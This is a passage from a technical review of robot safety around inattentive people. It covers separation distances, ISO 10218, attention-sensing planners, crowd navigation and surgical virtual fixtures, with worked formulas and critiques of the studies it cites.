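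A robot can combine the two methods. Bricher and Müller's experimental system uses a depth camera to find the person, or individual body parts, and instead of stopping the robot, slows it to a speed at which contact would be harmless. On a screwdriving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They tested few people on only that task, and do not present the system as ready for use. At the bench, a similar arm could fetch parts at full speed while the worker was far enough away, then slow to 0.4 m/s for the end of each delivery.

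### What the 2025 standard covers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that install robots in a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition did not cover robots working closely with people, so ISO published ISO/TS 15066 separately five years later. The 2025 edition includes much of that document in Part 2, so limits on force, pressure and speed are now part of the standard.

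The new edition also uses the term "collaborative application", which makes sense because the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. It adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter for people who are not watching because an intruder could remove their protection by raising a robot's speed limit over the network, without any visible sign.

Part 1 now includes risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A worker who reaches across the arm's path to catch a falling connector may be breaking a rule, but the designer can foresee it. By the same reasoning, the designer of the Moscow chess robot should have expected a child to move too soon.

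However, the standard would not have applied to that robot. In its description of Part 2, ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, consumer products, robots on mobile platforms and places open to the public. The standard therefore does not cover a surgeon's camera arm, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor or a robot performing at a show, although their designers could still use its calculations.

### Getting back the lost time

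The main objection to these methods is that they slow robots down. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, most often naming ISO/TS 15066.

One response is to use better information about how the person is moving. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built the separation limit into the software that controls the arm's movements. They define a margin

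h = d_min − C,

where d_min is the smallest distance that the person and the robot would reach if the robot started an emergency stop now, and C is the minimum allowed. The controller may choose only movements for which

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ sets how cautious it is. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. A standard safety filter assumes that the person moves at a constant speed, while this controller also uses the person's measured acceleration.

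In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, an arm completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task with the standard filter and 789 with the new controller. With another version, which let it swerve more freely, the arm completed 994 laps but missed more than a third of its target points and swung into the operator's workspace.

Parma and colleagues write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee depends on the prediction. In a test on a real robot arm, the arm sometimes kept moving toward the person after the margin had run out, because it could not reverse quickly enough. They suggest increasing C, which would give up some of the extra speed. An absorbed worker who suddenly reaches for something is a hard case for this method, because the reach begins with an acceleration that the sensors have not yet measured.

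It is safer to leave the safety rule alone and look for time elsewhere. Tonola and colleagues have the robot change its path as the person moves. It estimates the time for each stretch of a path as

expected time = normal time × λ,

where λ is the robot's planned speed toward the person divided by the highest safe speed, and is never less than 1. If the bench arm wants to move at 1.0 m/s where only 0.70 m/s is safe, λ is about 1.43, so a detour that avoids the slowdown is worthwhile if it takes less than 43% longer. In simulations and real experiments, this improved efficiency by up to 60% over standard methods. A separate safety module still enforces the speed limit, so a poor choice of path should cost only time.

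Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart studied how large the protective field should be. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep triggering stops. With a small field, the robot stops less often but has to move more slowly or brake harder. To find the best compromise, they recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts, then calculated how many stops each possible field would have caused. For one robot, they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average in the two workplaces they tested.

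Their method still assumes that a person may approach at 1.6 m/s. The camera only helps a safety engineer choose between fields that all meet the separation requirement, so an error in its data could waste time but not make the robot unsafe. Even so, only two companies agreed to a trial, and both were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

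This separation between performance and safety matters more for learned controllers, because engineers generally cannot show that a neural network will never command a dangerous movement. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend placing a safety filter between the network and the motors, which changes a commanded movement only as much as needed to keep it within the limits. The filter might have to intervene less often in the robots that Song and colleagues trained to pull back from people, but those robots would still need one.

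### How the margin wears away

A separation distance that was right at installation can become too short as brakes wear, loads change and dirt collects on sensors. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s needs 1.90 m of separation at first. Its deceleration then falls from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², its reaction time rises by 0.06 seconds, and the allowance for sensor error grows by 10 cm. The robot now needs about 2.86 m, and the weaker braking accounts for 70 cm of the increase.

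The original calculation would give a person 2.0 m from this robot 10 cm to spare, but the robot would actually be 86 cm too close. These figures are illustrative, but they show why measuring once at installation is not enough. Workers who are watching might notice that the arm takes longer to stop, and keep their distance without reporting it, but absorbed workers probably would not notice.

Software can also reduce the margin. In another invented example, Yang and colleagues describe an update to a robot's camera that raises its slowest typical response time from 72 to 128 milliseconds, while the robot's task success stays at 96%. At the speeds used at the bench, that delay would add about 15 cm to the required distance. An operator who checked only whether the robot still did its job would miss the delay. Yang and colleagues recommend recalculating the distance from cautious estimates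 of the robot's current condition, and slowing or stopping the robot when the gap is too small.

### Machines that cannot simply switch off

All these calculations assume that the robot can stop safely. An ordinary robot arm can do so by cutting power to its motors and braking, and it then stays still without power or software. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it was supposed to protect.

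*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fail-passive gap" for the problem that a humanoid's safe state, standing still and balanced, requires its control software to keep working. Stopping too hard can make the robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride.

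The Siemens team tested how far ordinary safety equipment could help. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 meter workspace, where it carried small cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain, which detects anything crossing a set of light beams, covered the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and software on the robot signaled the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The robot was also designed to stop if it lost the radio signal.

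Researchers cut the robot's communication in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall are statistically compatible with a true fall rate as high as about 22%. The researchers have not yet measured how the robot's stopping distance varies with speed.

The robot must keep a large distance from people because it stops slowly. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the width of the robot's workspace, and the robot may be walking toward the person too.

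Ding and colleagues do not claim that the humanoid meets industrial safety requirements. Established methods can assess the light curtain and the safety controller, but nobody knows how often the balancing software fails. A comparable system for ordinary machines, in which two monitored switches cut the power, has an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. No similar figure exists for the humanoid, so for now it is safer to keep people who are absorbed in something else out of its reach.

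### What a car may assume about other people

Cars cannot use the factory's assumption that a person might walk into their path at 1.6 m/s at any moment. A car passing a pedestrian 1.5 m from its path would have to be able to stop within 0.94 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it could drive past everyone on the sidewalk at no more than about 9 km/h.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, calls for developers of automated vehicles to make explicit assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users, such as how fast they may move and how hard they may brake. It lists the quantities developers need to consider in common situations but lets them choose the values.

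A related model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, shows how such an assumption works. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a version of it to set the gap to the car in front. The car in front may brake at up to b_L. The automated car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ before it brakes at *b*. If their speeds are v_L and *v*, the smallest safe gap is

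gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2b_L).

Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 6 m/s² and b_L is 8 m/s². The gap is then about 30 m. If the car in front could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would have to be 69 m. Assuming a limit on the other car's braking more than halves the distance.

*VLM-CASE* adjusts the calculation to conditions. If a wet road reduced the car's own braking to 4 m/s², the gap in this example would grow to about 58 m. *VLM-CASE* also adds distance when the car's sensors cannot see far ahead. A car could also add distance when its driver looks away, but it would first have to measure the driver's attention.

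This approach leaves people unprotected when they act outside its assumptions, some of which concern attention. For example, when two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, the Mobileye model assumes that both will brake after a response time, but a driver who is reading a phone may not. Such distraction is common enough among drivers and pedestrians that developers can foresee it. A cautious developer would also account for people who do not react at all, wherever the car can avoid them by itself.

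### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots that move among pedestrians face a similar choice. If a person can walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 8 square meters after one second and 32 square meters after two. With ten people in a hall of 100 square meters, the circles soon cover the whole floor. A robot that avoids everywhere a person might be then has nowhere to go, so it stops or turns back and forth.

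Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect prediction of each person's path would not solve it. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot unless people make one. Pedestrians get through because each expects the others to move a little.

Trautman and Krause's answer was to have the robot predict its own path and other people's together. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes this method as assuming that everyone cooperates to make room. That is probably realistic for most pedestrians, but not for someone looking at a phone. People who learn that the robot always gives way may also choose not to make room. The robot therefore still needs to be able to stop in time if the expected gap does not open.

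The robot can also try to avoid getting stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are going, works out where the robot might freeze or get in their way, and steers it around that area. In difficult situations, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. Because the robot steers around people, it relies less on them noticing it, but it needs enough space to do so.

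In a narrow passage, a robot may have no way around a person. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* describes robots that ask people for help or for permission to pass, which works only if the people are paying attention. It also describes a robot that lets the person through first and waits where it won't disturb them. Waiting delays the robot, but a person looking at a phone can walk past without noticing it.

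## Can the system tell who is paying attention, and should it act on that?

A robot that treats everyone as inattentive spends time avoiding people who would have moved out of its way. If it could tell who was attentive, it could detour and slow down only for the people who need it to. But it can only estimate attention from sensor data, and each of the usual signals can be misleading when someone is absorbed in a task.

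### Eyes, posture, heartbeat and footsteps

Gaze is the most obvious signal of attention. *Gaze-based Attention Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a system that uses a camera facing the worker to estimate where they are looking, then matches this to an area defined in advance. The test used videos of people doing an assembly task with a robot. Earlier tests of such systems guided people's gaze, which produced less varied head positions and viewing angles than real work does.

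Even a perfect gaze tracker would have labeled as attentive the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. It can also label someone as inattentive who has noticed a moving arm out of the corner of an eye. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) point out in *Attune* that eye tracking alone cannot determine why someone's attention shifted. Their tool, built for people who supervise several robots by video, replays the operators' glances to them afterward and prompts them for the reason. A worker at a bench can't stop after each glance to say whether they were checking the arm or looking past it for a connector.

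Posture is easier to read from a distance. People who text while walking tend to raise a forearm and tilt their head down, and a robot can detect this without a clear view of the face. But this posture is a sign of phone use, not of inattention in general. Someone concentrating on a call through earbuds may walk upright with their head up, and so may a blind pedestrian who doesn't know that a quiet robot is approaching.

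Physiological signals such as pupil size and heart rate show that something is happening in a person, but not what it is. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) treat pupil size as a sign of attention, arousal or mental effort, not as a direct measure of safety. In their experiment, 41 seated people pressed a button to stop a humanoid robot walking toward them. Each person did this with the robot's arms in four positions, both in a room five meters wide and in one half as wide. Room width affected people's pupil size and how comfortable they felt, but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot.

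Heart signals can also be slow. In *PRO-MIND*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) report that an earlier version of their system, which relied on small variations in the time between heartbeats, identified stress late. They added a camera to detect frantic movements.

The remaining signal is whether the person moves out of the way. Someone who steps aside for a robot has noticed it and is able and willing to move. This is the information the robot needs, and it can get it by tracking the person's position, without a view of their eyes or a sensor on their chest.

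### Inferring awareness from how someone walks

In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) built a robot planner around this signal. They call a person "concerned" if the person knows about the robot and will help avoid a collision, and "unconcerned" otherwise. Unconcerned people include a child who does not recognize the danger, a person with a visual impairment, and someone who sees the robot but expects it to make way. The planner doesn't need to distinguish between these cases, because none of these people will step aside.

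The planner assumes that people choose their next few steps to minimize a cost. With the weights Amiri and Hosseinzadeh use, it is

cost = Σ ( ‖x − g‖² + ‖u‖² + β θ₃ e^(−θ₄ d) ),

where x is the person's position, g is where they want to go, u is their velocity, d is their distance from the robot, and θ₃ and θ₄ set how strongly people avoid it. The first term makes people head for their goal, the second discourages hurrying, and the third is a penalty for being near the robot. The *danger-awareness coefficient* β is 1 for a concerned person and 0 for an unconcerned one. When β is 0 the penalty disappears, and the person walks as if the robot were not there.

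Real people don't always take the best step, so the planner assumes that they act at random some of the time. If ω is the share of random actions, then

P(action | β) = (1 − ω) × [1 if the action is best for that β, otherwise 0] + ω / (number of possible actions).

The person in this model can move at five speeds along each of two axes, including standing still and going backward, which gives 25 possible actions. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh set ω to 0.5, so the best action has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/25 = 52%, and each of the other 24 has a probability of 2%.

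After each action, the robot updates its belief *b*, which is the probability that the person is concerned, using Bayes' rule:

new *b* = P(action | β = 1) × *b* / [P(action | β = 1) × *b* + P(action | β = 0) × (1 − *b*)].

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the person is concerned, and the person walks straight on where a concerned person would have slowed down. The new belief is 0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5), or about 4%. A second step of the same kind cuts it to about 0.15%.

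| What the person does | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Belief afterward, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only for an unconcerned person | 2% | 52% | 4% |
| Best only for a concerned person | 52% | 2% | 96% |
| Best for both | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Best for neither | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The robot then divides the floor into cells and calculates the probability that the person will be in each one at each future step, weighting the concerned and unconcerned predictions by how likely it believes each to be. It may choose only movements with a predicted collision probability of at most 5%, and in practice it keeps half a meter away from every cell that reaches this limit. The 5% limit is less risky than it sounds because the robot makes a new plan at every step, so it usually has time to change course before a predicted collision happens.

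Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the planner on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. A laser scanner tracked the person's legs, and the robot updated its plan twice a second. The robot correctly distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one. Its measured deviation from its shortest path was 62% higher with the unconcerned person. This measure adds up the squared distance to the goal over time, so it increases when the robot waits as well as when it takes a detour, and the path was not necessarily 62% longer.

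The trial shows that the method can run on a real robot, but the robot moved at only about 0.1 m/s in each direction and met one person at a time. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh say the main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation, which grows quickly as the robot looks further ahead.

### Why unawareness can show too late

The third row of the table is a serious problem for this method. If a concerned and an unconcerned person would act the same way, watching them doesn't change the robot's belief. When the robot is ten meters away, both kinds of people walk toward their goal, so the robot can watch for several seconds and learn nothing. They act differently only when the robot is close enough for a concerned person to change course, when the least time is left. With two updates a second, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm between updates.

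*Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021), which introduced the coefficient, proposes that the robot send a signal and observe the response, because passive watching may not reveal enough. In the paper's simulations, a self-driving car flashes its headlights at a pedestrian who is crossing the road. If the pedestrian runs back to the sidewalk, the car drives on, and if the pedestrian keeps walking, it stops. The car therefore stops for an absorbed pedestrian who misses the flash. But a pedestrian who notices the car and misjudges its position may react late or run the wrong way, and the car's estimate of their awareness is then wrong too.

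How soon the two kinds of people start to differ depends on the penalty for being near the robot. With the weights printed in the 2025 paper, an extra meter of distance lowers this penalty by only about 0.02, which would rarely change anyone's best action. With the corresponding weights in the 2021 paper, an extra meter lowers it by about 1.8, so the 2025 weights may be a misprint.

The robot's starting belief also matters. If it works where 12% of people are distracted, and so starts with an 88% belief that a person is paying attention, one step that only an unconcerned person should take lowers that belief to 22% rather than 4%.

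The update also treats β as fixed, although people's attention changes. Suppose someone takes four steps that only a concerned person would take, and then gets out a phone. The robot needs four steps of contrary evidence, or two seconds, just to bring its belief back to 50%. A designer could reduce this delay by letting the belief drift back toward its starting value whenever the robot has no new evidence.

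### Counting the alarms that people ignore

A robot that works with the same people every day can also use their history. The algorithm from Washington State University that estimates workers' carelessness does this in a very simple way, which Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2024), in *Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Careless Humans*, set out in full. An alarm sounds when a worker should wait because the robot has not yet delivered the next part. If the worker goes ahead anyway, the robot counts a violation. Each worker's relative carelessness is

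carelessness = that worker's violations / everyone's violations,

and everyone gets an equal share until somebody commits the first one. The robot gives more weight to delays for workers with high scores, so it tends to serve them earlier and they have fewer alarms to ignore.

In simulations of the packaging line, careless workers ignored half their alarms. One such worker reduced efficiency by 11.7% under a planner that treated everyone alike, but by only 0.9% under the new planner. Averaged over all the cases with careless workers, violations were 73% less frequent under the new planner than under the equal-treatment planner.

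The score is a poor measure of attention. The first of four workers to ignore an alarm scores 100% and the others score zero, even if all four are equally careless. The count never goes down, so a worker who misses three alarms during a difficult batch in the morning still has them on record in the afternoon. The better the robot serves a worker, the fewer alarms they hear and the less evidence there is about their attention, and a worker whose parts always arrive on time provides none.

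But a wrong score does limited harm, because it changes only the order in which the robot serves people. The robot still does not place a part while it detects someone's hands in the shared area.

### A robot that looks for phones

A delivery robot in a corridor usually has no history with the people it meets and only a few seconds to watch them. Tadano and colleagues at Tohoku University therefore had their robot classify people by posture. Software finds 33 points on a person's body in a camera image, such as the wrists, elbows and hips, and turns them into 99 coordinates. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, then labels the person attentive or distracted. The right wrist, right elbow and neck influenced the label most, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to recognize people holding phones.

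The robot predicts the person's path and stays at least 0.3 m from it if the person is attentive and at least 0.5 m if they are distracted.

The classifier labeled 58 of 61 test images correctly, or 95.1%, but the paper is inconsistent about which mistakes it made. The text gives 37 images of distracted people and 24 of attentive people, while the results table reverses those numbers. The classifier missed one of 24 images of distracted people if the table is right, or two of 37 if the text is right. The text is more likely to be right, because about 60% of the training images showed distracted people, and 37 is about 60% of 61.

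Twelve graduate students then walked toward a robotic wheelchair in a corridor 3 m wide, 21 times each (252 trials). In some trials they texted the whole way, in others not at all, and in the rest they started or stopped halfway. The wheelchair used one of three methods. The baseline avoided whatever its laser scanner detected, without predicting anyone's path. The second predicted paths and gave everyone a margin of 0.5 m, and the third was the adaptive method.

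| | Baseline | 0.5 m for everyone | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived smoothness (out of 7) | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Perceived predictability (out of 7) | 3.69 | 4.01 | 4.48 |
| Perceived safety (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.69 | 5.07 |
| Average smallest distance from the person | not comparable | 0.94 m | 1.01 m |
| Travel time | 16.8 s | 17.0 s | 16.9 s |

The baseline detected the pedestrian only 39% of the time, so its distances are not comparable. The differences in smoothness and predictability were statistically significant, and Tadano and colleagues conclude that responding to attention made the robot's behavior easier to interpret.

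This conclusion is doubtful, because the adaptive method was never set to be more cautious than the method it beat. Both used a margin of 0.5 m around a texting person, and the adaptive method used a smaller one around an attentive person. The higher ratings must come from how it treated attentive people, from its switches between the two margins, or from chance. Strangely, the wheelchair moved further sideways with the adaptive method for 10 of the 12 participants, even though its margin was never larger. The study suggests that people did not mind a smaller margin while they were paying attention, but it doesn't show that the classifier protects people who are not.

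Some people who began texting partway through a trial commented that the robot's direction was unsteady or unclear. The classifier labels each image separately, so its output can switch back and forth while someone changes posture. Eight of the 12 participants said that the adaptive method was the one they noticed most while using a phone, so these texters were still aware of the robot, but people absorbed in a real conversation might not be.

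### How sure does a robot need to be?

Whether a 95% accurate classifier is good enough depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that a robot meets someone in a corridor and can yield by slowing down and moving over, which costs 1 unit of delay. If it does not yield, an attentive person steps aside, but the robot hits an unaware person 5% of the time, and a collision costs 1,000 units. If *p* is the chance that the person is unaware, not yielding costs *p* × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50*p* on average. The robot should therefore yield whenever *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. In general, it should yield when

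*p* > cost of yielding / (chance of hitting an unaware person × cost of a collision).

To find *p* for someone the classifier has labeled attentive, the robot also needs to know how common distraction is. If 12% of people are distracted, which is the low end of the range that Tadano and colleagues cite, then using the table of results as printed,

*p* = (0.12 × 1/24) / (0.12 × 1/24 + 0.88 × 35/37) = 0.6%.

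This is below 2%, so the robot need not yield. If 45% of people are distracted, someone the system judges attentive still has a 3.5% chance of being distracted, so the robot should yield to them too.

| Share of people who are distracted | Chance that an "attentive" person is distracted, table as printed | Same chance if the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 45% | 3.5% | 4.4% |

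The contradiction in the paper does not affect either decision. An "attentive" verdict should be ignored once the share of distracted people reaches a threshold between 27% and 32%, depending on which version is right. A robot could therefore need different rules for different corridors, or for the same corridor at different times of day.

The small number of test images matters more. One miss in 24 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 21%. At that rate, even where only 12% of people are distracted, someone the system judged attentive would still have about a 3% chance of being distracted, and the robot should yield to everyone.

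The penalties in this example are invented, and 1,000 for a collision is too low. In the hospital corridor used by 200 people an hour, 12%, or 24 people, would be distracted. The classifier would label one of those 24 attentive each hour, and the robot would hit 5% of the people mislabeled this way, or one every 20 hours. No hospital would accept that. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.2%. Even people the classifier labels attentive are then too likely to be distracted, so the robot should always yield. Sensing attention is therefore of little use for this decision where collisions are serious and yielding does little harm.

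### Adding caution or also removing it

Designers disagree about whether attention sensing should only make a machine more careful with inattentive people or also let it be less careful with attentive ones. The second option is tempting in the corridor example because a classifier can save time there only by identifying people the robot doesn't need to yield to. When 12% to 45% of people are distracted, a robot without a classifier should already yield to everyone, so a classifier that could only add caution would change nothing.

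Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots*, tested the second option on an assembly task. Their robot arm moves faster while the worker is looking at it, slows as it gets further from where they are looking, and drops to a safe speed when it leaves their field of view. Twenty-six people assembled a wooden box with the arm. They took an average of 143 seconds when the arm's speed did not adapt, 121 seconds (15% less) when it adapted to their gaze, and 117 seconds when it also adapted to their mental workload, estimated from pupil size. The number of assembly errors did not change significantly.

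The argument for this approach is that a worker who is watching the arm can recognize a likely contact and avoid it. Lagomarsino and colleagues add that an overly cautious arm can frustrate workers with slow, wide movements.

The argument against letting sensing reduce caution is that the two kinds of error are unequal. Wrongly labeling a worker attentive would take protection away from someone who needs it, whereas if sensing can only add caution, that worker keeps the normal protection. The experiment by Manzardo and colleagues does not settle this, because none of the measures they list counts contacts or near misses.

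Attention can also lapse faster than a robot arm can stop. The arm at the assembly bench needs 1.05 m of separation when it moves at 1.0 m/s. If it kept moving at that speed 80 cm from the worker because the worker was watching, it would be 25 cm too close as soon as the worker looked away.

Whether a system adds or removes caution depends on the starting point. A designer who would have given everyone 0.3 m would see the margins Tadano and colleagues use as extra caution, while one who would have given everyone 0.5 m would see them as a relaxation. A better test is whether the setting for attentive people would still be safe for someone who never looks up. If it would, a sensing error can only waste time or make people uncomfortable.

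*PRO-MIND* has a structure that could pass this test, with two zones around the worker. The robot steers around the outer zone so that the worker feels safe, and it stops if it enters the inner one. When the camera detects that the worker is distracted or under greater mental strain, the system increases the separation or stops the robot. Both zones depend on the worker's attention, but a more cautious designer could fix the inner zone with the standard separation formula and let only the outer one vary with attention.

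It is also possible to leave attention out. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, rate the safety of a person near a mobile robot from distance, relative speed and direction alone. For a person straight ahead, and with the setting they use to assess safety, the index is

(*d* − *v*²/2*A* − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46),

where *d* is the distance in meters, *v* is the speed at which the two are approaching each other and *A* is the robot's strongest braking. The index is 1 or more when the robot would stop more than 3.7 m away, and 0 or less when it could not stop before coming within 46 cm. For someone 2 m away, with an approach speed of 1 m/s and braking of 1 m/s², it is 0.32, whether the person is watching the robot or reading a message.

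### Movements that a distracted person can still read

A robot can move in a way that takes little attention to understand, instead of measuring attention. Researchers call motion *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer from it what the robot will do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested whether legible motion still works when people are distracted.

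They model the observer's guess about the robot's intention as

P(intention) = e^(−C/λ) / Σ e^(−C′/λ),

where C is how costly the robot's movement so far would be if that were its intention, the sum covers all the possible intentions, and λ stands for inattention. Suppose that the movement has a cost of 1 if the robot means to pass on the left and 2 if it means to pass on the right. An observer with a λ of 0.5 is 88% sure that it will pass on the left. With a λ of 5, the observer is only 55% sure. A robot can compensate by exaggerating its movement to the left, which makes the difference in cost larger.

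Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway past a robot while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. When the robot exaggerated which side it would pass on, it was clear 2.35 seconds before the two were closest that they would pass comfortably, compared with only 0.81 seconds when the robot gave no such cue. People also walked more smoothly past the exaggerating robot. The researchers compared these results with those of 45 undistracted people from an earlier study and found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit, although this does not prove that distraction had no effect.

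These walkers had spare attention, since 91% answered every question correctly. They also did most of the avoiding, and even the exaggerating robot contributed only 24% of it. Legible motion therefore helps people who are half aware of a robot, but someone who never looks up still depends on the robot to stop or go around them.

### What the sensors record about workers

Attention sensing collects much more data than separation-distance sensing, which needs only a person's distance and perhaps their speed. *PRO-MIND* records a worker's attention, mental effort and body movements with a camera, and their heartbeat with an electrocardiogram. Workers can reasonably object that their employer could use this data for other purposes. A gaze record shows how often someone looked up from their work, and a heart recording can reveal an illness. Few workers can freely refuse if their job depends on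 agreeing, and visitors who walk past the camera may never have been given the choice.

The use of such data can shift from safety to productivity even within one system. *PRO-MIND* uses its estimate of stress to choose how fast the arm works, aiming "to maximise productivity without perilously increasing workers' psycho-physical stress". A worker may not want their heart data used to find the fastest pace they can tolerate. But the same feature also slows the arm for a tired worker, which a fixed-pace robot would not do.

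A carelessness score is easy to misuse. It ranks workers by the alarms they ignored, so a manager could use it as grounds for discipline. The score would be poor evidence, since one missed alarm can give a worker a score of 100%.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Estimating a worker's stress to keep a robot arm away from them might qualify for the exception, but using the same estimate to set the pace of work might not.

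Designers can reduce the problem by choosing the least revealing signal that is sufficient. The laser scanner that Amiri and Hosseinzadeh used detects legs, not faces. A posture classifier can run on the robot and delete each image right after classifying it. This would not work for the carelessness score, which needs a history. Also, if the robot deleted everything, nobody could check after an accident whether it had labeled the injured person attentive. It could instead keep the last few minutes of labels, without the images, and store them longer only if it touches someone or makes an emergency stop.

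## What if the machine cannot keep its distance, as in surgery and sport?

A surgical robot works inside the patient's body, and a chess robot reaches over the same board as its opponent, so neither can keep a protective separation distance. A sudden stop may also be unsafe if the robot is gripping an artery or a child's finger. The designer therefore has to decide what the machine may touch, how hard it may press, and what it should do when something goes wrong.

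An anesthetized patient cannot respond, so their safety usually depends on a surgeon who is absorbed in the operation. *Surgery 4.0* points out that most "robotic surgery" is remote control, with the surgeon commanding every movement. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work this way.

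### Limits on where a tool can go

A *virtual fixture* is a software limit that resists or blocks a tool's movement. *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback* compares using one to drawing a line with a ruler, which lets the hand move along the edge but not across it. Some guide a tool along a planned path, for example when drilling bone, and others keep it out of forbidden areas, such as around a major artery.

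This is possible because software sits between the surgeon's hand and the tool. As *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* explains, the controller can push back on the surgeon's hand through the control handle, or it can cancel the command to enter the region. The simplest way to push back is to imitate a spring:

resisting force = stiffness × distance past the boundary.

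If the boundary has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimeter, a surgeon who drifts 2 mm past it feels a force of 2 newtons. An absorbed surgeon might push through that. Canceling any command to move past the boundary is safer, but a surgeon who has to reach a bleeding vessel on the other side then needs a quick way to switch the limit off.

The same measurement could trigger a warning instead. *SlicerROS2* (2025) describes a "Breach Warning" module that calculates how far a tool is from critical anatomy. Unlike a virtual fixture that blocks the tool, a warning works only if the surgeon notices it.

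However, a virtual fixture protects a position in space, and the organ may not be there. The software usually takes the boundary from scans made before the operation and aligns them with the patient. *Enhancing Surgical Vision* describes a test on cadavers in which this alignment was off by 1.28 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 5% of them are larger than 2 mm. A boundary drawn 1 mm outside a nerve could then lie inside the nerve. A safe boundary needs

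margin ≥ alignment error + tissue movement + tool overshoot.

Adding invented figures of 2 mm, 3 mm and 0.5 mm gives a margin of 5.5 mm, which may leave no room to operate in a narrow passage. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* distinguishes static boundaries, which ignore changes in the tissue, from dynamic ones, which adjust to them. A dynamic boundary can have a smaller margin, but only while the system can recognize the tissue, and blood or smoke may prevent that.

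### Holding still, letting go or pulling back

In keyhole surgery, instruments enter the body through narrow ports. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, explain that a rigid instrument in a port can only slide in and out, turn, and tilt in two directions. A robot that jerked its arm sideways to escape a problem would therefore push the instrument against the patient's abdominal wall. It has to withdraw the instrument along its shaft, and even that can tear tissue if the jaws are closed on something.

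The best response depends on what the instrument is doing. The suggestions below follow from the mechanics and have not come out of trials.

| What the instrument is doing | Danger of pulling back | Danger of letting go | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping a blood vessel | Tearing it | Bleeding | Hold with a light, steady force |
| Moving with empty jaws | Small, if it follows its shaft | None | Stop, then withdraw slowly |
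| Cutting with electric current | Cutting along the way out | Moving tissue that is still being cut | Switch off the current, then hold |
| Holding the surgeon's thread | Pulling out a stitch | Loosening a stitch | Hold, but let the thread run if the surgeon pulls |

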